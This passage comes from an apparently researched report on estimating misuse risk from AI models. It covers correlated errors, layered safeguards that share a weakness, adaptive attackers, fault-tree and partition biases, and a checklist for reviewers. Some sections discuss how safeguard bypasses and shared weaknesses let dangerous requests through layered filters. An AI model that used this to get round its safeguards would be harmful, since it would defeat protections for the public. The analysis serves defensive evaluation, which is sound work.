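The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high at the same time, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. Multiplying their averages is reliable only when the covariance is small.

### How linked errors widen the range

Dependence also affects how uncertain the result is. Suppose a risk model multiplies five factors, and the experts' uncertainty about each one has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The true value of each factor then has a 90% chance of lying within 6.6 times the middle estimate in either direction. If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ (on a logarithmic scale), the standard deviation of the product, in orders of magnitude, is

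**0.5 × √(5 + 20ρ)**

| Correlation between factors | 90% range around the middle estimate | Chance that the risk is over 100 times the middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 70-fold either way | 4% |
| 0.3 | 530-fold either way | 11% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 13,000-fold either way | 21% |

When the factors are independent, an estimate that is too high often offsets one that is too low. Correlation reduces this offsetting. An organiser who multiplies all five low ends together, and then all five high ends, is in effect assuming full correlation and gets the 13,000-fold range.

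A correlation of 0.3 also raises the mean from 27 times to about 1,500 times the middle estimate. Real means would rise less, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A reviewer who compares expected harm with a threshold still needs to account for correlation, because it affects the mean as well as the error bars.

Ranges widen like this in practice. The specialists and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's model of lone attackers gave ranges spanning about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the annual chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

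Errors are likely to be linked when several estimates rest on one judgement. If an expert underestimates how capable an AI model is, their figures for attempts, success and severity will probably all be too low. A Monte Carlo simulation, which combines thousands of random draws for each input, leaves out these links if it draws the inputs separately. Murray and colleagues kept part of the link by using one expert's answers for each run.

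Some errors offset each other. If records show the number of successful attacks but not the number of attempts, an expert who raises the estimate of attempts has to lower the success probability. For two factors with the same uncertainty as above, the 90% range of the product is about 15-fold in either direction if they are independent, but only 3-fold if their correlation is −0.8. Assuming independence would greatly overstate the uncertainty left by the records.

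### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

Layers of safeguards can share a weakness, much as two reactor pumps can share a power supply. Suppose a model has three layers, each of which misses 5% of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, 5% × 5% × 5%, or 0.0125%, of the requests get through all three. But if a request that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the share is 5% × 50% × 50%, or 1.25%, which is 100 times as high.

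Testers can't distinguish these cases by testing each layer separately, because each layer can miss 5% of all requests in both cases. They have to run the layers together or record what happens to the requests that get past the first layer.

We should expect shared weaknesses, because developers may train two classifiers on the same examples, and a team that designs all three layers may make the same mistake about what is dangerous in each. Nuclear engineers often allow for this by assigning a fixed share of each component's failures to a common cause. If a tenth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three, about 0.51% of requests get through, nearly all of them because of that shared cause. This is 40 times the figure for independent layers.

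A shared weakness also lowers the value of adding more protection of the same kind. A fourth independent layer with a 5% miss rate would cut the number of requests that get through by a factor of 20. But if requests that pass the other three layers have a 50% chance of passing the fourth, it only halves that number.

Attackers can share a cause of success too. In the example, the safeguarded model leads to 1.4 expected successes a year. If these are independent, the chance of five or more in a year is 1.4%. If instead a bypass stays public throughout one year in ten, with 4 successes expected in those years and 1.1 in the others, the long-run average is still 1.4, but the chance of five or more in a year triples to 4.2%.

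### When capability and willingness rise together

The link between attackers' ability and their willingness to try is especially important for AI. Righetti varied both quantities for science graduates and calculated expected deaths per year, starting from a baseline of about 2,000.

| Change for graduates | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 10% | Under 10,000 |
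| Serious attempts rise from 0.03 to 1 per million people | Under 33,000 |
| Both | Over 100,000 |

The model multiplies the two quantities, so if one rises tenfold and the other 33-fold, the graduates' part of the risk rises about 330-fold. An analyst who calculated the two increases separately and added them would get a small fraction of that.

One attempt per million is more than three times the top of Righetti's 90% range for graduates, so the last row is an extreme case rather than a forecast. Still, a model that makes success more likely could plausibly also increase the number of attempts. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance, and warns that leaving this effect out could greatly understate the risk.

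### The dispute over attackers who adapt

American counter-terrorism analysts use the same three-part formula, which they call threat × vulnerability × consequence. They have argued for years about whether it works against attackers who study defences and change their plans, as people who misuse AI models can.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticised methods that used this formula to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure. A central objection is that the formula omits correlations between its terms, and that these correlations can reverse its rankings. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) restates this objection.

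In an invented example, pathway A averages 100 attempts a year and a 2% success rate, while pathway B averages 100 attempts and 2.5%. Multiplying the averages puts B higher, with 2.5 successes a year against 2. But attackers on A might make more attempts when defences are weak, so that years with 150 attempts at 3.5% alternate with years with 50 attempts at 0.5%. On B, amateurs might join in busy years, so that 150 attempts at 1% alternate with 50 at 4%. A then averages 2.75 successes a year and B 1.75, which reverses the ranking.

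The dispute became heated over a 2006 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. A committee of scientists reviewed it, and their criticisms in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) ranged from mathematical mistakes to the way it modelled terrorists' behaviour. A draft said that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) complained that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures.

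They also argued that the method would have led its users to dismiss the attacks of 11 September 2001, because experts would have given tiny probabilities to that choice of target and weapon. This part of their case is weaker, because any fully specified plot is improbable, but a risk model adds up the probabilities of many plots, and the total need not be small. The more serious problem is that the probabilities stay fixed when defences change.

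In a technical review of the draft, DHS (2008) replied that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning. It also criticised the committee's alternative, which assumed that attackers would choose whatever caused the most harm. DHS argued that even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict which choices would do so, and that a realistic model would need data on attackers' beliefs, which nobody had. It added that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities, but agreement between two analyses by the same department is weak evidence that either predicts what attackers will do.

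Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that any probability, whether about a terrorist or a storm, depends on what the person estimating it knows. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers act on their own information, which may be better than the defender's.

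In their main example, an attacker can afford one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the target is undefended. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each to 200,000. Brown and Cox's assumptions imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
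|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can learn nothing, they choose B, and the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can learn through research that B would fail, they switch to A in 40% of cases, and concentrating on B is the worse choice. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in every row. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst case consistent with what the defender knows. Here, that means protecting both.

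Brown and Cox also show how historical success rates can mislead. In their invented records, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and those of type B 11%, so A looks like the bigger weakness. But elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Type B works better for both groups, and looks worse overall only because the elite nearly always used A. Strengthening the defences against A could push the elite towards the attack at which they do best. (The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst should hesitate before relying on it.)

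The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on when attackers choose to start, because those who wait for a good opportunity succeed more often than those who don't. In the safeguard example, if a quarter of the attackers who would have started in other months start in the month of the bypass instead, the added harm rises from $30.8 million to about $61 million, even though there are still 200 attempts a year.

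Ezell objected in a letter that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample can't show how often the formula misleads people in practice, or that another method does better. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts predicted political and military events slightly worse than chance. An attacker-choice model needs experts to judge what adversaries want, and those judgements also deserve little trust if experts are that poor at predicting what adversaries will do.

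The debate was narrower than the number of publications suggests. Brown sat on the committee, and Ezell and a co-author, Detlof von Winterfeldt, wrote the literature review that DHS attached to its reply.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can give a sensible probability for an attack while knowing less than the attacker. That is enough to estimate the risk under one fixed set of safeguards, but as Brown and Cox point out, the same probability can't simply be carried over when the safeguards change. A safeguard review compares several situations, so it needs separate estimates of attempts and success for each. Even then, it will miss attackers who move to a pathway that nobody listed.

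### Four ways to handle dependence

| Remedy | What someone has to supply | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional questions | Estimates of one quantity at several values of another | One or two strong links | The number of questions grows quickly |
| Scenarios | A few common causes, their probabilities, and a full set of estimates for each | Events that change several quantities at once | Causes that nobody thought of |
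| Copulas | A distribution for each quantity, and the strength and pattern of the links | Errors that are linked for unclear reasons | Little evidence about the links |
| Attacker-choice models | Attackers' options, aims and knowledge | Safeguards that might divert attackers | Results that depend on guesses about aims |

**Conditional questions** are the easiest place to start. After an expert has estimated the number of attempts, the organisers can ask, "If there turned out to be 300 attempts instead of 200, how many in 1,000 would succeed?" An expert who thinks the extra attempts would come mostly from amateurs will lower the rate, while one who thinks they would come because a bypass was circulating will raise it. The answers also help show why the expert thinks the quantities are linked. But if one quantity depends on four others, each with three possible levels, an expert would need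 to give 81 answers to describe the dependence.

**Scenarios** avoid most of those combinations by specifying the common cause. Suppose that in an ordinary year there are 200 attempts and the safeguards hold, so the model adds $20 million of harm. In a bad year, a bypass is public for three months and there are 300 attempts, spread evenly over the year. The average success rate is about 1.03%, and the added harm is $103.75 million. If experts give a bad year a 20% chance, the expected added harm is 80% × $20 million + 20% × $103.75 million, or $36.75 million. The decision-maker can see that the model would stay within the limit in most years and far exceed it in the rest.

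**Copulas** join separate probability distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. In a common version, a computer draws two random numbers from bell curves with a chosen correlation and converts each into a percentile. If these are the 90th and 80th, it takes the 90th percentile of the experts' distribution for attempts (say 400) and the 80th percentile of their distribution for the success probability (say 1.1%). It multiplies the two values, then repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

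Few experts could say whether a correlation should be 0.2 or 0.6, so the organisers can instead ask, "If the number of attempts turned out to be in the top tenth of your range, what is the chance that the success probability would be above your middle estimate?" An answer of 50% suggests independence, and one of 84% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

The pattern of dependence between two quantities matters as well as its strength. With a correlation of 0.5, this copula gives a 1.2% chance that both quantities are in the top 5% of their distributions, compared with 0.25% if they are independent. Some other copulas with the same correlation make joint extremes more common, and experts rarely have the evidence to choose between them. Running the calculation with several correlations and patterns, as a stress test, is therefore better than presenting one copula as a finding.

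With **attacker-choice models**, the analyst calculates what attackers would do rather than asking experts how likely they are to do it. The analyst lists the attackers' options, goals and knowledge, then works out their best choice under each set of safeguards. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending two-level models of this kind, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and then picks a defence. A simple case is the cautious assumption that an attacker facing slow safeguards will work without the AI model if that offers better odds of success.

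These models don't have to assume that attackers know everything. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory with risk analysis and doesn't assume that each side knows what the other knows. The defender can put probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs. This partly answers DHS's objection, though someone still has to estimate those probabilities. The two camps have also moved closer together. Von Winterfeldt, who had defended the use of probabilities for terrorists' decisions, later worked on a model that includes the attacker's choices (Garcia and von Winterfeldt, 2016, *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*).

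For most safeguard reviews, a few scenarios and one or two conditional questions are probably the best use of experts' time, because they cover the dependencies that people can explain. An attacker-choice model is worth the extra work when the developer is choosing between safeguards that would lead attackers to take different approaches.

### Finding the disagreement that could change the decision

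Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when the inputs change. It is most useful to a reviewer when it works backwards from the threshold to show how wrong each estimate would have to be to reverse the decision. In the example, the safeguarded model adds $20 million a year and the threshold is $30 million.

| Quantity, with the others held fixed | Value used | Value at which the model reaches the limit |
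|---|---|---|
| Success probability with the safeguarded model | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Attempts with the safeguarded model | 200 | 229 |
| Attempts in every situation | 200 | 300 |
| Harm per success in every situation | $50 million | $75 million |
| Time for which a shared bypass works | None | 28 days |

The decision is much more sensitive to the effect of the release on attempts than to the general level of attempts. A 14% rise caused by the release is enough to reach the limit, while a rise that would happen with or without the model has to be 50%. An organiser who asks only for "the number of attempts" will not learn which kind of rise the experts have in mind.

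Changing one quantity at a time can make a release look safer than it is. If the release raises attempts by 10%, the model adds $27 million in harm. If a bypass works for half a month, the model adds $25.4 million. Either change is acceptable alone, but together they bring the added harm to $33 million. Organisers should therefore also vary pairs of quantities that are likely to change together, as Righetti did with capability and willingness.

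The scenarios also have a break-even point. If added harm is $20 million in an ordinary year and $103.75 million in a bad one, the model exceeds the limit when the chance of a bad year is above 12%. Two experts who put that chance at 1% and 8% would reach the same decision, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If they instead put it at 8% and 16%, their estimates would differ only by a factor of two but lead to different decisions.

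Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change the decision, even when it makes the predictions more accurate. The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to where more research is needed. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about success probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and the other quantities have no such limit. A small disagreement about the success probability could still matter more, as the gap between 0.7% and 0.8% in the table shows.

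The organisers can find which disagreement between two reviewers matters by swapping their estimates one at a time. Suppose reviewer A expects 200 attempts with the safeguarded model and $40 million of harm per success, while reviewer B expects 300 attempts and $60 million. Both expect 200 attempts without AI, and they agree on the success rates.

| Attempts with the safeguarded model | Harm per success | Added harm per year | Within the $30 million limit? |
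|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (A) | $40 million (A) | $16 million | Yes |
| 200 (A) | $60 million (B) | $24 million | Yes |
| 300 (B) | $40 million (A) | $44 million | No |
| 300 (B) | $60 million (B) | $66 million | No |

The reviewers' decisions depend on whether the release would attract another 100 attempts a year, and further debate about the cost of an attack would not change either verdict. The organisers should therefore look for evidence of how a release affects the number of attempts, such as how that number changed after earlier releases of comparable models.

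## Finding what the breakdown leaves out or distorts

Swapping two reviewers' estimates shows which number matters, but it can't reveal a mistake they share because they use the same formula. The formula may leave out a way of causing harm, or it may bias the result up or down regardless of what the experts believe. Most of these errors have a predictable direction, so an outsider can often tell whether a result is likely to be too high or too low without having better numbers.

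### Routes that nobody drew

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers one pathway in great detail. It addresses all other pathways with a single claim, that none of them lets the model push the risk above the threshold. The only evidence it lists for this claim is experts' assessment of the model's capability tests.

An old experiment suggests that people accept claims like this too easily. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

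| Branches | Students, full tree | Students, cut tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, cut tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel system and engine | 53.3% | 85.7% | 55.7% | 78.5% |
| Starting system, ignition system and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown | 38.1% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

With three branches gone, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% for the students and 44.1% for the mechanics. The students moved only about 6 of the missing 39 percentage points to that category, and the mechanics about 16 of 38, although the instructions had warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. In a follow-up study, people who saw a tree with branches removed also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. A missing route therefore lowers the estimated total and makes the remaining routes look more important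 than they are.

The researchers compared people's answers with each other, not with repair records. Some of the answers must be wrong because they conflict, but nobody knows which tree gave the more accurate percentages.

In the invented example of criminals attacking company networks, the safeguarded model adds $35 million of harm a year on one pathway, and the limit is $50 million. If the limit covers all pathways, the model passes only if this one accounts for at least 70% of the total added harm. It is useful to ask experts whether it does, but not right after they have spent two days on a diagram of that pathway, because they may overestimate its share. The students who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches would have put those three well above 70%, while the students who saw the full tree put them at 53%.

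*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the effect: that unlisted causes don't come to mind, that people aren't sure what "other" includes, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Organisers can reduce all three problems by asking experts to list pathways on their own before seeing a diagram.

Separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many pathways are still missing. Suppose one group lists 12 pathways and another lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's pathways, so its 10 may be about half of all the pathways, which suggests a total of 20. The two lists contain 16 different pathways, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The true total is probably higher, because both groups will think of the obvious pathways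 first.

Slovic and colleagues also list things that experts tend to overlook, and these make good prompts for reviewers. One is how people respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also encouraged building on the flood plain, and average yearly losses ended up higher than before. A reviewer could ask which of their own security measures hospitals or software companies might drop once they believe that AI developers are blocking attackers.

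If there are too many pathways to study, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing an easy case, such as a task that is close to legitimate work. If testers can't get the model's help with that, they probably can't get it for harder cases. The developer still has to show that the chosen case is the easiest.

### Categories that change the answer

A more complete list of routes is better, but the way the organisers divide it can shift the answers too. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If H is the event and A is the alternative,

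**judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))**

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Spelling out the parts of an event tends to increase its support. Suppose that "the attack succeeds" has a support of 1 and "the attack fails" has 9, so the judged chance of success is 10%. If a report divides success into several specific routes and its support rises to 1.5, the judged chance becomes 14%. If the report instead divides failure into all the ways that safeguards could stop the attack, and the support for failure rises to 13.5, the chance of success falls to 7%. Neither report needs to contain any new evidence.

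A developer's report tends to describe the safeguards in detail, while a critic's report details the attacks, and this difference alone may lead their readers to different estimates. Tversky and Koehler found that this effect was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities, which is another reason to ask "how many of 100 attempts" instead of "how likely".

Spelling out what an event includes doesn't always raise its estimated probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students about the chances of various events. Mentioning a typical example barely changed the average estimate, from 56% to 57%, but mentioning an untypical one lowered it to 45%, which contradicts support theory. A reviewer illustrating a pathway should therefore use its ordinary forms, because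 an exotic example may make the whole pathway seem less likely.

The number of categories matters as well. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for every category they are shown. They call this partition dependence. They think that people start with equal shares and then don't adjust them enough. In a simple version, with *n* categories and a pull of strength *w*,

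**stated share = (1 − *w*) × real belief + *w* ÷ *n***

This could badly distort the severity question. The expert in the earlier example believed that 2 in 1,000 successful attacks would cost more than $10 billion, and the average loss was $50 million. The question divided losses into five bands. With a pull of only 5%, the expert would put 12 in 1,000 attacks in the top band, and the average would rise to $240 million. If the organisers had used three bands, with everything above $100 million in one, the same pull would have given an average of about $85 million. (This assumes that the average loss within each band stays the same.)

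Partition dependence leads people to overestimate the probability of rare categories and underestimate that of common ones. It therefore usually makes disasters look too likely, and more so if the organisers split disasters into many categories. The 5% is invented, and the actual size of the bias varies. Fox and Clemen found less bias in people who knew the subject well, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related study from 2003, mostly confirmed the effect but found it weaker.

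Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) studied questionnaires that experts fill in without an interviewer. Answers were also biased towards the expert's previous answers, and the size of the bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they shared a page. The researchers suggest estimating the bias and correcting for it. A simpler check is to give half the experts five bands and the other half three, then see whether the averages agree.

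### Too many steps

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, for a combined chance of about 1.6%. After Trump had cleared four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

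In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast as an example of a general mistake. People list the stages an event requires, give each a moderate probability and multiply, which makes almost any event look unlikely. Trump did win the nomination, but one surprising result can't show that 2% was unreasonable. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate might have been sensible, but objects to the method used to reach it. Giving each of the six stages 80% instead of 50% would have produced a 26% chance.

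Such a large difference can come from failing to take into account that the group got through the earlier steps. Suppose an expert thinks a criminal group is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of getting through each of six steps, or weak, with a 10% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance of success. But a group that gets through the first step is probably strong, so its chance at the second is 82%, and from the third step onwards it is about 90%. The chance of getting through all six is 27%, and multiplying the six separate estimates gives a figure 17 times too low.

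Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should update rarely update enough, because imagining that four stages have gone well convinces them less than watching it happen.

The list of stages may also omit other ways of reaching the same point. In the earlier three-step attack, 20% of groups get in and 2% succeed. If half of the groups that fail at the first step can get in by some other route, 60% get in and 6% succeed.

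Finally, people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If an attack has 20 easy steps and attackers get through each 99.9% of the time, the attack succeeds 98% of the time. An expert who never goes above 95% for any step will put it at 36% at most. Yudkowsky points out that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more steps.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability in the estimate already assumed success at the earlier steps. Multiplying the probabilities is then correct by definition, and any error must lie in the probabilities themselves or in routes to success that the estimate leaves out. Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully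 account for them, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

Kaufman also defended the method with the example of conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of people will complete each step of a process. Kaufman says these estimates do much better than a single guess. But a business can usually count the people at each step, and nobody can do that for attackers. Kaufman is right about the arithmetic, but a panel is still likely to make the mistake Yudkowsky warned about. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out that there is little direct evidence on how often this happens in real forecasts.

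A long list of pathways creates the opposite error. If a worried reviewer lists 50 independent ways to cause a disaster and gives each a 1% chance because they're unwilling to go lower, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. Catch-all categories can cause the same error. An early version of Kaufman's cryonics estimate had so many of them that the chance of failing for some "other" reason reached 75%.

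Organisers can leave out steps that nearly every attacker gets through, as SaferAI does for parts of its cyber models. They can also let experts give answers such as 99.9% or 0.01%. Before asking about a late step, they can ask the expert to describe the kind of group that would have got that far.

### Caution at every step

Reviewers often deal with uncertainty by choosing a pessimistic value for each input. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, explains why the result is then more pessimistic than any of the inputs. Suppose a risk model multiplies five independent factors with equally uncertain lognormal distributions, and the reviewer sets each at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the product is 5 × 1.645 single-factor standard deviations above its median, but its own standard deviation is only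 √5 times that of one factor. The result is therefore √5 × 1.645, or 3.68, standard deviations above the median, close to the 99.99th percentile. The chance that the true risk is higher is about 1 in 8,500, while the reviewer probably intended 1 in 20.

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) also compares the stacked estimate with the true 95th percentile of the result. If the uncertainty about each factor has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the stacked estimate is about 190 times too high. In the published risk assessments that Cullen examined, the overestimate was very large in some cases and slight in others. The overestimate is smaller when the errors are linked, and if all five factors rise and fall together, the stacked estimate is exactly the 95th percentile.

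Clymer and colleagues make cautious choices almost everywhere. They hire skilled testers, let them start with the easiest requests, and let them submit as many answers as they like without a penalty for wrong ones, although a real attacker who acted on a wrong answer would lose time. Experts then make cautious estimates of the remaining inputs. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit, and they suggest ways to make some of the choices more realistic with extra work.

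This approach suits a developer who only wants to show that the risk is below a limit, because a model that passes with every input set too high would also pass with realistic ones. But if the model fails, the reviewer learns very little, since the realistic figure could be a hundred times lower. Decision-makers who see many such failures may also start to ignore them or raise the limit to compensate, and the cautious inputs would then no longer provide any protection.

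Some caution is defensible. In a National Academies report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks, some committee members argued that the agency's default assumptions should be both scientifically plausible and protective of public health. A cautious value for one poorly understood input can meet both standards, but cautious values for five inputs are unlikely to give a plausible result. It is better to enter realistic ranges, run the simulation and then choose a cautious percentile of the result. A reviewer who can't run a simulation could set each of the five inputs at its 77th percentile, which puts their product at about its 95th percentile.

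Choosing high values to be cautious can also backfire when the result is a difference between two situations. The cautious choice for the baseline is a low value, because a higher baseline reduces the estimate of added harm. If a reviewer of the invented example raises the baseline success rate from 2% to 3%, the baseline harm rises from $40 million to $60 million a year and the added harm falls from $35 million to $15 million.

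### Measurements that replace the real quantity

Many quantities in a risk formula are hard to measure, so reviewers measure something similar and easier, known as a proxy. The time paid testers need to get past the safeguards is a proxy for the time attackers would need. Developers may also use harmless questions as proxies for dangerous ones, but Clymer and colleagues note that the answers to the harmless questions may be on the internet. Testers who already know an answer can easily spot and correct the model's mistakes, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

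The error usually goes the other way once a developer tries to improve the proxy. For example, OpenAI's refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5% with Astra. If an attacker kept trying, each try had the same independent chance of working, and there were no other safeguards, the average number of tries needed would rise from between 2 and 3 to about 12. The share of requests that get through falls by nearly 80%, but this may delay the attacker by only a few minutes. A company could keep raising its refusal rate this way without adding much to the delay, which is the quantity the formula uses. To limit this problem, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' requests, except through the routine updates that fix newly found bypasses.

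The organisers should add a factor to the formula, with its own range, that links the proxy to the real quantity. In the earlier example of a delay that attackers have to outlast, testers needed 60 days and the safeguarded model's uplift was 0.2 percentage points. If attackers needed only half that time, the uplift would be about 0.55 points. An expert who has watched both testers and criminals at work can estimate this factor if the organisers ask for it.

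### Precision that nobody supplied

A simulation can make a result look more certain than the evidence behind it. Suppose the experts know only that there will be between 20 and 100 attempts a year and that between 1% and 5% will succeed. There could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 successes a year. If an analyst assumes that every value in each range is equally likely and that the two quantities are independent, the simulation gives a narrower 90% range of 0.5 to 3.8. The extra precision comes entirely from those two assumptions. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya note in *When input distributions are unknown* that analysts commonly have to make such assumptions because the evidence is often too sparse to determine a distribution.

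Experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow. When people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value, 2% of true values should fall outside, but Slovic and colleagues report that 20% to 50% do. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

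Ranges that are too narrow can also lower the estimate of expected harm, as with the lognormal death tolls earlier. Draft guidance from the White House budget office in 2006, which the National Academies reviewed, called for agencies to give a range of plausible estimates whenever they quantify a risk. The organisers of a safeguard review should also rerun the calculation with differently shaped distributions. If that moves the estimated added harm from $35 million to $55 million, it isn't clear that the model stays under a $50 million limit, however many simulations were run.

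### Formulas chosen for their answers

Several formulas may be defensible, and someone who knows roughly what result each will give can choose the most convenient. In the earlier calculations for the attacks on company networks, the safeguarded model's added harm was $35 million a year with the original baseline, $5 million if a rival's weakly protected model is part of the baseline, and $68 million if skilled attackers do more damage than others. Total harm in the first calculation was $75 million. With a $50 million limit, a developer could report $35 million or $5 million and pass, and a critic could report $68 million or $75 million and object. Both might sincerely believe they had chosen the right formula.

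Kaufman had a good defence against this charge over cryonics, because he set a threshold before building the model and planned to sign up if the estimate exceeded it. Reviewers can do the same by writing down the formula, the baseline and the limit before any expert gives a number. If the experts then find a real mistake in the formula, the organisers should correct it and publish the results of both versions.

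### A checklist for an outside reviewer

1. Write your own list of pathways before reading the developer's. Ask why the developer dropped any that appear only on yours.
2. Work out what share of the total added harm the studied pathways must account for if the model is to pass, and ask people who haven't seen the diagram whether that is realistic.
3. Have a few experts answer again with some categories merged or split. If the total moves, widen the range to include both answers.
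4. Check that each question about a later step concerns only attackers who completed the earlier ones, and look for ways around each step.
5. Count the inputs that someone set cautiously and recalculate with middle estimates. Check that nobody has set the baseline high in the name of caution.
6. For each test score, name the real-world quantity it represents, find the estimate that links the two, and ask whether the developer trained the safeguards on the test.
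7. Ask who chose the shape of each distribution and on what evidence. Then calculate the lowest and highest results that the inputs allow.
8. Ask when the developer fixed the formula, the baseline and the limit, and request the results of every version it tried.

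## Checking the result against a direct estimate

Organisers can also check a breakdown by asking the same experts for the overall risk without giving them a formula. If this direct estimate is far from the calculated one, at least one of the two is wrong. The calculated estimate is not always the one to trust, because people are not always more accurate when they estimate a quantity in parts. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with questions that an almanac can answer, and the results are mixed.

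### Experiments with almanac questions

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as American tobacco production. About half estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated several parts of it, and the researchers combined them. One question was how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent to a radio contest. Respondents given the split version estimated the area's population, the share of people in high school, the share of high-school students who entered, and the number of cards each entrant wrote.

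Splitting the question gave the more accurate typical answer in 11 of 13 comparisons and tied in another. For tobacco, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. The gains tended to be largest for the least familiar quantities, but large errors remained. For postcards, where the true number was 66.5 million, direct answers were typically wrong by a factor of 831 in one group of students and 351 in another, and split answers by factors of 148 and 185. Of the five questions, the postcard question is the most like estimating attempted attacks, because the students had to guess how many people would do something unusual and how much effort they would put in.

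MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when splitting helps. They suspected that it was most useful for very large numbers, which people find hard to judge. The 1975 article had misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. In their experiment, 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The errors below show how many times too high or too low a typical answer was, so 1 means no error.

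| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
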